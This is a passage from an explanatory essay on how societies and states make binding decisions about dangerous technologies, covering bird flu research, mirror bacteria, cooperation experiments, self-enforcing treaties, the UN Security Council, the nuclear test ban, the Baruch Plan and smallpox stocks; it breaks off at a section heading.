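The public had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the issue. After months of hearings, the panel recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. This is only one case, but the residents came to understand a technical dispute and did not simply choose the most cautious option.

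### Bird flu research

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in their own work, after two teams modified a bird flu virus in ways that raised fears of a pandemic. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers appear to have kept to it. But it covered only new experiments, and both teams published their results in 2012, after an American advisory board withdrew its request that they leave out details. In January 2013, largely the same researchers declared the pause over. Funders and health officials took part in the discussions, but the people who would have been exposed to an accident had no vote on either decision.

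The American government has since changed its rules several times. It stopped funding some of this research in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under a new review system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for another policy due to start on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

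The White House approved the replacement in July 2026. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research," which gives biological agents certain harmful new properties, and requires an independent body to review borderline projects. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), written for a group that campaigns against such work, says the funding ban covers experiments like those of 2012. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the starting date and reports concerns that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

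Experts disagree about the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research partly because its wording is vague. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, says it could prove too loose or too strict. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The funding ban also doesn't stop privately funded laboratories. The government wants to regulate their research too, but Congress would have to pass a law.

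Flu researchers made the first decision, and the White House made the latest one. The change brought in outsiders, but it also moved the power to decide from one small group to another. Most of the people who would be exposed to a pandemic live outside the United States and had no say in either decision.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use all the opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet, but 38 scientists called on researchers in December 2024 not to try (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They feared that such bacteria could escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

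At a 2018 workshop on synthetic cells, none of the 80 or 90 specialists thought mirror cells were a bad idea, according to the biologist John Glass, an attendee quoted in *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* (DeMarco, 2025). Several groups received funding to start work on them. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning included experts in immunology, ecology and biosecurity as well as people who build synthetic cells. Several had once hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after studying the danger, according to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

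The change therefore came partly from new evidence and partly from including people with different expertise. The specialists in 2018 were unanimous, but the danger lay mostly outside their field, so their agreement was weak evidence about it, and more votes from the same specialists would not have helped.

Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists, officials and funders met in Paris in June 2025. According to the Institut Pasteur, the scientists and ethicists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A footnote to ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) also bans US federal funding for creating mirror organisms. But Huxiu reports that no government has yet made it illegal to create them.

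Professionals outside these meetings were less certain. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports live polls of 125 people, many of whom worked in university biosafety programmes or federal oversight. When asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36% didn't know, 34% said very or extremely risky, and 30% said slightly or moderately risky. 42% were unsure whether to prohibit research aimed at creating it. The Paris meeting and these polls both consulted informed people, but a group that relied on the meeting would have more reason to impose a ban than one that relied on the polls.

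Nobody is known to have broken the restraint on creating mirror microbes, but it has hardly been tested. DeMarco reports estimates that creating them would take 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Scientists also give up little by agreeing, because they can keep working on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. The public, most governments and the people who might one day be able to create such bacteria have had little part in the decision. In a March 2026 warning quoted by BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board said that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so increase the number of actors who might attempt it.

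## What makes a decision hold against those who reject it?

Suppose the hundred decision-makers have settled who may vote and how large a majority they need, and ninety vote against the technology. The ten who lost can still use it. A binding decision covers those who voted against it and actually constrains them. A holdout is an actor that stays outside an agreement or refuses to comply with it. The flu researchers and the biologists who gave up mirror bacteria mostly agreed with the limits they accepted, so their restraint is weak evidence about how to stop people who disagree.

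### A vote that binds everyone

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested how much it matters whether a vote binds everyone. Groups of five drew on a shared pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance of another. Players gained nothing by leaving units for strangers in later groups.

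When players chose freely, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but only four of the 18 games that went on to a second group still had a full pool, and no pool lasted until the fourth group. In another version, each player proposed an amount and everyone took the median proposal, and all 20 pools survived. In a third version, the median rule applied to only three of the five players, while the other two took what they liked without knowing the result of the vote. The table combines these results with figures from the supplement to *Cooperating with the future*.

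| Rule | First groups that left a full pool | Pools surviving 15 generations in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 20% | close to 0% |
| Vote binds three of five | 70% | 1.5% |
| Vote binds all five | 100% | 84% |

The simulations reshuffled the real players into new groups. Some groups had three heavy takers, so even the full vote occasionally failed. The partial vote did quite well in a single round, but a pool with about a three-in-four chance of surviving each round has less than a 2% chance of surviving fifteen. A partly binding rule may therefore look successful for years before it fails.

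The full vote worked for two reasons. First, a group needed only three moderate players instead of five. If 68% of people are moderate and groups form at random, all five members are moderate only about 15% of the time, but at least three are about 81% of the time. Second, more people played moderately. Many are what economists call conditional cooperators, who hold back if others do but don't want to be exploited. Because the vote applied to everyone, they had less to fear, and the share of moderate players rose to 88%. At that level, a group has a moderate majority about 99% of the time.

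The partial vote weakened both effects. Three voters who took 10 units each left 20 for the two players outside the vote. If one of those two took 20, the pool would be exhausted unless the other took nothing. Voting also can't help if most people are selfish, since a selfish majority would vote to take everything.

### Testing the result again

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original in 13 of them. Hauser and colleagues' experiment was one of the successes, according to FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in a database of replications.

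Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, then made the danger harder to judge by telling half of the groups only that the limit, set at 40 units, lay between 30 and 50. With a binding vote, 87.5% of groups that knew the limit preserved the pool, as did 84.6% of those that did not. Without a vote, the figures were 16.7% and 23.1%. Because the limit was always 40, the experiment doesn't show how many pools would have survived if it had been 30.

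Balmford and colleagues also separated the two reasons why voting works. They took the amounts that players had chosen freely, sorted them into new groups by computer, and calculated what would have happened under a median rule.

| Choices and rule | Pools preserved, limit known | Pools preserved, limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Free choices, added up | 19% | 8% |
| The same free choices under a median rule | 33% | 56% |
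| Choices of players who knew they were voting | 90% | 78% |

When players knew the limit, most of the improvement came from changes in their behaviour. Without that knowledge, most of it came from the rule itself, because free choices varied more widely and taking the median limited the effect of extreme ones.

These experiments involved small sums and little conflict. Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through an online job site, paid them 50 cents to take part and let them earn up to another dollar. They excluded about half of the recruits for failing a test of the rules. An outvoted player who had to take 10 units instead of 20 lost about 50 cents. More importantly, the researchers' software carried out the vote, as it did the payments in the cooling game, so nobody could disobey. The experiments therefore show what a binding vote can achieve without showing how to make a vote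 binding.

### When the danger falls on the players themselves

In Hauser and colleagues' game, players who took heavily from the shared pool harmed only later groups. A catastrophic technology also endangers the people who use it, so they might hold back out of fear for themselves, even if no one enforces the decision.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, gave each member of a group of six €40, which they could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of €120, players lost whatever they had kept with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. A player who paid a fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group reached the target. In a group that paid nothing, a player could expect to keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk of loss, €20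 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Five of ten groups reached the target at 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%.

Groups do better if they can talk first and know exactly how much they need to do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could contribute ten chips that cost €0.10 each and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member €0.05, but if the group contributed too few, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, players announced a group target and a personal pledge, neither binding.

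When groups knew they needed 150 chips, 18 of 20 avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than pledged. When the requirement was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, groups contributed fewer than 80 chips on average. Catastrophe was certain for 16 of these 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four.

The payoffs explain the difference. If a group needs 150 chips to avert catastrophe and everyone else contributes 15, a player who withholds five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15 in the catastrophe. If the requirement is uncertain, each extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. A player who pays €1 for that chip gets back €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip earns, while the whole group gets €2.

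A binding vote would change that calculation. If everyone must contribute one more chip, a player still pays €1, but the group adds ten chips, which are worth €2 to her. She would therefore vote for a contribution she would not make alone. This may be why uncertainty badly damaged voluntary pledges but did little damage to the votes in Balmford and colleagues' experiment, although the two games also differ in other ways.

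When the threshold for disaster is known, Barrett writes in a paper on climate treaties, "nature herself enforces an agreement." *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg) reports a later experiment in which cooperation succeeded when uncertainty about the threshold was small and failed when it was large. With the payoffs of the 2012 game, cooperation begins to fail when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. For new technologies, the uncertainty will often be too large for cooperation to succeed. If each version of a technology is slightly more dangerous than the last and nobody knows where disaster begins, each developer can reasonably think that its own next step is unlikely to cause it.

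Governments also negotiate through leaders who have to please voters at home. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), elected representatives played a similar game. Groups tended to elect selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer players to make up most of the difference. Others can make up a shortfall in money or emissions cuts, but if one country uses a technology that endangers everyone, other countries can't remove the danger by refraining from using it themselves.

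### Agreements that enforce themselves

Players can do some of the enforcing themselves. In a laboratory version of Hauser and colleagues' game with groups of three, a third of later groups inherited something when players could pay to fine members of their own group, compared with 14% when they could not. A binding vote helped much more than fines did. States also have to do their own enforcing, because no world government can make them keep their promises.

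In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asks which agreements would last if every country were free to leave. A game in lecture notes by Pavlova (2018) can illustrate the problem. Ten countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each cut costs the country making it 7 and gives every one of the ten countries a benefit of 5. A country that cuts alone loses 2 (5 − 7), so none does, and all get 0. If all ten cut, each gets 50 − 7 = 43.

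Now suppose that the countries in an agreement do whatever is best for them as a group. Two members would both cut, because each cut costs 7 and brings the pair 10, leaving each with 3. Neither would leave, because the other would then stop cutting and both would get 0. Three members would get 8 each, but one that left would get 10, because the remaining two would keep cutting. The agreement therefore shrinks to two. The stable size is the smallest number of members that can gain by cutting together, and it depends on the cost of a cut.

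| Cost of a cut | Members of the stable agreement | Total gain with that agreement | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 86 | 430 |
| 22 | 5 | 140 | 280 |
| 46 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

When cuts are cheap and cooperation would bring the greatest gains, only two of the ten countries cooperate. All ten cooperate when cuts are so expensive that there is little to gain, because the agreement would then collapse if even one left. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation in games of this kind. The limit depends on the problem and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

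These results depend partly on how far ahead countries look. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* studies governments that predict how others will respond if they join or leave an agreement. In the game with a cost of 7, a country that leaves an agreement of four might expect a second to follow, because an agreement of three is unstable. It would then get 10 as an outsider, compared with 13 if it stayed, so it stays. Agreements of six, eight and ten are stable for the same reason. A country that left the full agreement of ten would get 40 after a second departure, compared with 43 if it stayed.

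That result is much more hopeful, but it depends on a fragile prediction. If the country expected the other nine to carry on without it, it would expect to get 45 by leaving, and so it would leave. Members also have a reason to promise that they will leave if anyone else does, but they have a reason to break that promise too, because once someone has left, the rest usually do better by continuing.

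### Making it costly to stay out

A minimum participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only if a set number of countries join, is meant to make that promise credible. If the ten countries set the number at ten, a country that refuses gets 0 instead of 43, so all of them should join. But any one country can then block the treaty, as it could under a unanimity rule. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine would get 38 each by going ahead anyway and 0 by giving up, so the tenth may refuse in the hope that they will change the rules. A lower number is easier to reach but leaves some countries outside. *How to cooperate in the emissions game* notes that such clauses may increase participation but make the agreement more complicated.

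A clause that sets how many members a treaty needs to take effect works better if joining becomes more attractive as more countries join. Trade restrictions can have this effect. Suppose joining costs a country a net 2, and each member's restrictions on trade with outsiders cost each outsider 0.5. A country then does better by joining once at least five others have, because staying out would cost it 2.5. With nine members, staying out costs 4.5. If the treaty took effect with six members, the remaining countries would therefore join, but if it took effect with two, both would leave.

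Barrett and Dannenberg cite the treaty that protects the ozone layer as a case where trade restrictions worked in this way. They add that technical standards can have a similar effect if they become more useful as more countries adopt them. Both work only if countries expect others to join. A minimum participation clause can give them that assurance, and the restrictions then keep countries in the agreement.

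Trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat to use them less credible. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a way around this for climate policy. Members of a "climate club" would adopt a common minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. The revenue would give members a reason to keep the tariff. Nordhaus preferred a flat tariff to one based on the carbon in each product, because most of a country's emissions come from things it doesn't export, such as electricity. In his simulations, agreements without penalties achieved very little, while a small tariff could hold together a large club that cut emissions substantially. The tariff worked less well at high carbon prices, because countries then saved more by staying out.

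### One holdout among ten

Sanctions that work well for emissions may fail for a dangerous technology. Suppose a penalty gives each of ten countries a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. On average, 90% of the intended emissions cuts would happen. But if one country's use of a technology is enough to expose everyone to catastrophe, all ten must refrain, and the chance of that is only 35%. To raise it to 90%, the penalty would have to give each country about a 99% chance of complying.

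A climate club can start with some countries and add others later. But if nine of ten capable countries give up a dangerous technology, they lose its benefits and are still exposed to the danger from the tenth. A treaty banning the technology would therefore need a minimum participation clause that delays the ban until every country able to use the technology has joined, which gives each of them a veto.

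Restraint is in one respect easier to achieve with a dangerous technology than with pollution. A country that pollutes while others cut their emissions still benefits from the cleaner world, but a country that believes a technology is likely to kill everyone gains nothing by using it while others refrain. The ninety pessimists among the hundred therefore need no sanctions to hold back. The people who may not hold back are those who believe the danger is small or who would profit from taking the risk. They can also influence cautious countries, which may decide that they might as well be first if someone else is going to use the technology anyway. The conditional cooperators in Hauser and colleagues' experiment faced the same problem when two players were free to ignore the vote.

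A penalty has to outweigh what the holdout expects to gain. In the earlier example, each of the ten owners stood to gain 4 if the technology worked (the benefit of 1 that everyone received plus an extra profit of 3) and to lose 99 in a catastrophe, so each expected to gain 1.94 at a 2% risk. An owner would pay a penalty only if the technology worked, since nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction, so the penalty would have to be at least 1.94/0.98, or about 2. If the owner had only a 50% chance of being caught, it would have to be about 4.

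Whether a penalty deters an owner depends on his own estimate of the risk. An owner who puts the risk at 0.05% expects a gain of 0.9995 × 4 − 0.0005 × 99, or about 3.95, so a penalty of 2 would not stop him even if he were sure to be caught. People who reject a decision because they think the danger is exaggerated are therefore harder to deter than the majority would expect from its own estimate of the risk. Success might also make them rich or powerful enough to resist punishment. For both reasons, stopping a project before it finishes is safer than threatening to punish its owners afterwards.

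### Inspections, scarce inputs and threats

Stopping a project early depends on finding it. If inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a secret project that takes five years, they have an 83% chance of finding it before it is complete. If the project takes one year, the chance is only 30%. Verification works best for technologies that need large, unusual facilities and a long time to build, and worst for those that a small team could develop quickly in an ordinary laboratory.

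Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose that one of a hundred laboratories is breaking a ban, and that an inspection detects a violation 90% of the time but wrongly accuses an innocent laboratory 5% of the time. Inspecting all hundred would produce, on average, about five false accusations and 0.9 correct ones, so only about 15% of the accused would be guilty. Automatic sanctions would mostly punish laboratories that had obeyed the ban. The group needs a second, independent check before it acts, and enough time to carry it out.

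Even imperfect inspections can reassure countries that are willing to hold back but afraid of being the only ones. If a country refuses to let inspectors in, or admits that it is using the technology and carries on, the others will know it is a holdout but will still need someone to stop it.

Controlling a scarce input can make holdouts less common. If only three companies make the equipment a technology depends on, preventing its use requires those three to refuse to sell the equipment, rather than a hundred possible users to refrain. If each actor is 99% reliable and acts independently, the chance that none fails is about 97% with three companies, compared with 37% with a hundred users.

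The protection from controls on equipment sales may not last. A ban raises the price buyers will pay, which gives suppliers a reason to cheat and others a reason to make their own equipment. A cheaper method that doesn't need the equipment would make the controls ineffective. Controls also don't stop countries that already have what they need, and the supplier countries are often the most able to use the technology. Controls can still delay a project and make it easier to detect, which gives inspectors more time.

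The last resort is a threat to destroy the project or harm the country behind it. The threat could work even against a country that has signed no agreement, because others need only know where the project is and be able to reach it. But a government will weigh the threat by how likely others are to carry it out. If it cares only about the average result, a 5% chance of a penalty of 40 deters it no more than a penalty of 2 that is sure to happen. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could cause a catastrophe of its own, so a nuclear-armed holdout may not believe the threat.

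A threat also has to come with a promise not to carry it out if the country complies. If a government expects an attack whether or not it stops, it has no reason to stop and may hurry to finish. Inspections can protect a country under suspicion by letting it prove that it has stopped.

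## How can sovereign states reach a decision that binds objectors?

A national parliament can ban a dangerous technology by majority vote and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Nobody has that power over all the world's governments, so a state that loses a vote can usually go ahead without breaking any law. Governments have found several ways to bind one another, but all of them leave gaps that a determined objector can use.

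### Consent as a decision rule

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight people died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch, and France objected that no rule of international law allowed the prosecution. The judges of the Permanent Court of International Justice split evenly, and the court ruled for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote. It held that the rules binding states come from their own free will, and that courts may not presume restrictions on states' independence (Pavel 2025, *The ethics of state consent to international law*).

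Requiring every state's consent favours whoever wants to go ahead, since one state can use a dangerous technology alone, while a ban that covers every state needs all of them to agree. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, gives the example of an upriver state that may pollute a river if no treaty or customary rule forbids it. Its downstream neighbour has to persuade, pay or threaten it to stop.

Consent also does not protect states outside an agreement. Guzman notes that the members of OPEC have all consented to a cartel that harms most other countries. If three governments agreed to release particles into the stratosphere, the other 190 members of the United Nations would have no vote.

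A government that negotiates a ban still has several chances to refuse it. It can decline to sign, sign but not ratify, ratify with reservations, or withdraw later. It can also avoid the courts. In the 1990s Canada wanted to board Spanish and Portuguese fishing boats in international waters. Two days before passing a law that allowed this, it told the International Court of Justice that it no longer accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes.

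A few rules bind states that never agreed to them. Customary law, which grows out of what states generally do and regard as obligatory, applies to every state except one that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming. A government keen on a new technology would probably object from the start. Even an objector has to obey the handful of rules called *jus cogens*, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, but states have no accepted procedure for adding to them.

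The most relevant rule of customary international law is the duty not to cause serious harm across borders. In 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that this duty extends to the climate system. But Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, doubt that customary law would deter a state from cooling the planet on its own. A state that thought its project was safe would deny that it would cause any harm.

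### Agreeing in advance to be outvoted

States can consent once to a procedure that may later overrule them. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, the parties can speed up the phase-out of a chemical without each government ratifying the change. They must try for consensus first, but if that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them, six months after official notice.

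The double majority matters because about 150 of the 198 parties are developing countries, which could reach two thirds by themselves. The original treaty required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. The parties changed this rule in 1990, when they needed China and India to join.

The procedure let the parties react quickly to bad news. In 1987 they agreed to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. They have made all such adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The possibility of a vote may still have helped them agree, since a government that expects to lose has a reason to compromise. *Collective Decision-Making in International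 Governance* describes regular conferences of treaty members like these as "international legislatures."

This power covers only chemicals already on the treaty's list. To add a new group, the parties have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. They amended it in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate. A state can also leave the protocol on a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. A similar treaty could tighten limits on a technology that its members had already agreed to control, but an objector would have time to leave before using the technology.

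The European Union goes further by allowing its governments to outvote one another on many subjects. A law passes if 55% of them, representing 65% of the population, vote in favour, and courts then apply it. Guzman considers the EU the greatest example of international cooperation so far and attributes this to its willingness to outvote members. But in 2015, when a majority overruled Hungary and three other countries on relocating 120,000 asylum seekers, Hungary took none. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that Hungary had broken the law, more than two years after the scheme had expired. A ruling that late would be useless against a technology that could cause a catastrophe in its first month.

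### Laws from the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council can bind all 193 member states without their individual consent. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen, and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) may vote against it. On 28 April 2004 the Council used this power to adopt Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, questioned whether fifteen states should legislate for the world, but it voted in favour and the resolution passed unanimously. The Council has extended the mandate of the committee that monitors the resolution until November 2032.

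The resolution shows that a small body can set a rule for every state in a single day. It also shows that the permanent members will accept such a rule when it doesn't restrict their own weapons programmes. The rule concerns private groups, defined as those acting without a state's lawful authority, so it doesn't restrict any government's weapons programme.

The veto makes a UN Security Council resolution much harder to pass than the nine-vote threshold alone would. Suppose each of the fifteen members independently has a 90% chance of supporting a resolution, and nobody abstains. Without the veto, the resolution would pass more than 99.9% of the time. With the veto, all five permanent members have to support it, and the chance of passing falls to 59%. If each member instead had a 50% chance of supporting the resolution, the veto would reduce its chance of passing from 30% to 2.6%.

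The Security Council has mostly used its binding powers on weaker states. Guzman cites a count of 477 resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. Only 21 date from the Cold War, and almost all of the 477 concerned conflicts in particular places. Pavel adds that the permanent members shield themselves and their allies. For example, the Council referred suspected crimes in Sudan and Libya to the International Criminal Court but has not done so for China.

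Even a weak state can defy a unanimous UN Security Council. After North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop and imposed sanctions, but the country tested five more. In March 2024 Russia vetoed extending the mandate of the experts who monitored those sanctions, although thirteen Council members voted in favour. The other states cannot abolish the veto on their own, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five that have the veto.

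### Treaties that wait for named states

A treaty can avoid leaving out the most important countries if it takes effect only once they have joined. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44 states that had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations, and all 44 must ratify it before the ban becomes binding.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only if 44 listed states ratify it. India, one of those states, refused to sign, partly because it objected to a clause that put pressure on it to join. It blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, which worked by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. This allowed the treaty to be adopted despite India's objection, but India's ratification was still required.

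The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. More than 170 states have ratified, but the treaty still cannot take effect without these nine. Even if each of the 44 had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 41%.

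The treaty has had some effect even though it is not yet in force. States have built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. No country except North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear test explosion since 1998. But inspectors can't demand to visit a suspected site until the treaty enters into force.

Two other nuclear treaties had easier conditions for taking effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it. Guzman thinks it may have greatly reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. But the four holdouts he lists (India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan) are the ones that wanted the bomb most, and all have acquired it. The treaty banning nuclear weapons outright needed ratification by any fifty states. It took effect in January 2021,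 but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Guzman uses the term "doomsday" approach for a rule that nobody is bound until everyone joins. Like the strictest of the participation clauses described earlier, this rule gives a veto to any state that would rather have no treaty.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every stage of atomic energy that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

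Baruch's advisers started from a report by a group that included Oppenheimer. The report relied on early warning, since any country that seized a dangerous plant would reveal its intentions long before it had a bomb. Baruch added punishment and insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," so that the Soviet Union would not be able to block action against itself if it broke the rules.

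The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan in the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss inspection and enforcement. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Each side had reasons to fear the other's plan. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no guarantee that anyone could detect a Soviet one. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and accept majority decisions in an organization where the United States could usually count on a majority, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council did not adopt the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb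 in August 1949.

A compromise on the veto might not have saved the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb, and even without a veto, the other states would have needed to go to war, or credibly threaten to, if he had continued. The plan received ten votes in favour, but a large majority can do little when the only likely holdout is a great power.

### When nobody may object

Many international bodies decide by consensus, meaning a proposal passes if nobody formally objects. Unlike a unanimous vote, consensus lets a doubtful government stay silent instead of voting in favour. But it gives the status quo the same advantage, as the fate of the last smallpox virus shows.

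The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The only known stocks of live virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 1996 the WHO's governing assembly recommended destroying them on 30 June 1999. In 1999 it postponed the destruction to 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research, without setting a new deadline. In 2011 the United States and others sought a five-year delay, opponents objected, and the members agreed to discuss the matter again in three years. In 2014 they again failed to agree on a date.

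The WHO's constitution lets its assembly decide important questions by a two-thirds vote and others by a simple majority. Members have preferred consensus on whether to destroy the remaining smallpox virus, perhaps because a vote would have settled little. The assembly can only recommend destruction, and the virus is held by two of the governments that most want to keep it.

Supporters of the delay argue, reasonably, that destroying the smallpox virus is irreversible and that researchers want it for testing drugs and vaccines. But keeping it carries a risk that most of the world has not accepted. The last person known to die of smallpox, in 1978, was a photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. Canadian scientists have since built the related horsepox virus from DNA they ordered by post. This weakens both sides' arguments, because it suggests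 that smallpox could also be rebuilt and that the danger would remain even if the stocks were destroyed.

The WHO also treats silence as consent when its assembly adopts health regulations, which bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. Amendments on pandemics took effect this way in September 2025, without each government having to ratify them. This procedure binds states that are indifferent or slow, but determined objectors can still opt out, as the United States did two months before the amendments took effect.

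### Decisions that bind nobody

Governments often approve restrictions that don't bind them. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis for it and states had considered the risks. They exempted small, controlled experiments. Rhodes and Kemp note that some people treat this decision as a moratorium, but it is not binding, the convention has no way to enforce it, and the United States, one of the countries most able to cool the planet, is not a party.

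The parties to the London Protocol, which restricts dumping at sea, tried to turn a similar recommendation into law. In 2008 they had agreed that, except for legitimate research, nobody should fertilize the ocean, for example by adding iron to make plankton grow and absorb carbon. In July 2012 a company backed by a Canadian village put about a hundred tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific. The next year the parties adopted an amendment that would make the limits binding. Ten years later, six of the protocol's fifty or so members had accepted it. The amendment takes effect once two thirds accept it, and it binds only those that do.

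Non-binding recommendations can change behaviour, because officials and funders may not want to be seen ignoring them. Other governments can also cite them when they complain. But the states most likely to follow them are those that had little wish to go ahead with the technology anyway.

The table compares these procedures in a world of a hundred states, where ninety want to ban a technology and ten, including a permanent member of the Security Council, want to use it.

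| Procedure | Result | States bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty | takes effect among those who join | 90 |
| Vote under a treaty that all hundred have already joined | ban passes | 100, until some withdraw |
| Security Council resolution | vetoed | 0 |
| Treaty that needs all hundred to ratify | never takes effect | 0 |
| Consensus | no decision | 0 |
| Recommendation by majority | ban passes | 0 |

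Only the second procedure binds the ten, and it requires them to have joined before they knew that they would lose.

### Which dangers the law covers

In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp surveyed the rules for dangers that could kill at least a tenth of the world's population. They found that even well-known dangers had weak rules and that some dangers had almost none, though some details have changed since then.

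| Danger | Main rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | many treaties on testing, spread and stockpiles | arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter |
| Biological weapons | a complete ban | no inspections |
| Climate change | UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | weak compliance, no plan for sudden tipping points |
| Solar geoengineering | non-binding decisions | no binding rules on research or use |
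| Giant volcanic eruptions | networks of scientists | no global body responsible |

States have banned both chemical and biological weapons, but they support the two bans very unequally. The organization that enforces the chemical ban had around 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million a year and the right to inspect, while the biological ban had three staff and no inspections. Negotiators had spent years on an inspection agreement for biological weapons, but gave up after the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspection would have been harder than for chemical weapons because pathogens are small and easy to grow, but the support that states provide still hardly reflects how dangerous the weapons are.

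Other rules cover a technology only if someone uses it with bad intentions. After the United States tried to manipulate the weather in the Vietnam War, a 1976 convention forbade states to use changes to the environment as a weapon. Its preamble welcomes peaceful uses of such changes, so it doesn't prevent a well-meaning government from cooling the planet.

Rhodes and Kemp also found that no central body had the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response to them. When a new danger appears, therefore, there tend to be no rules specific to it.

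### Does consent protect states?

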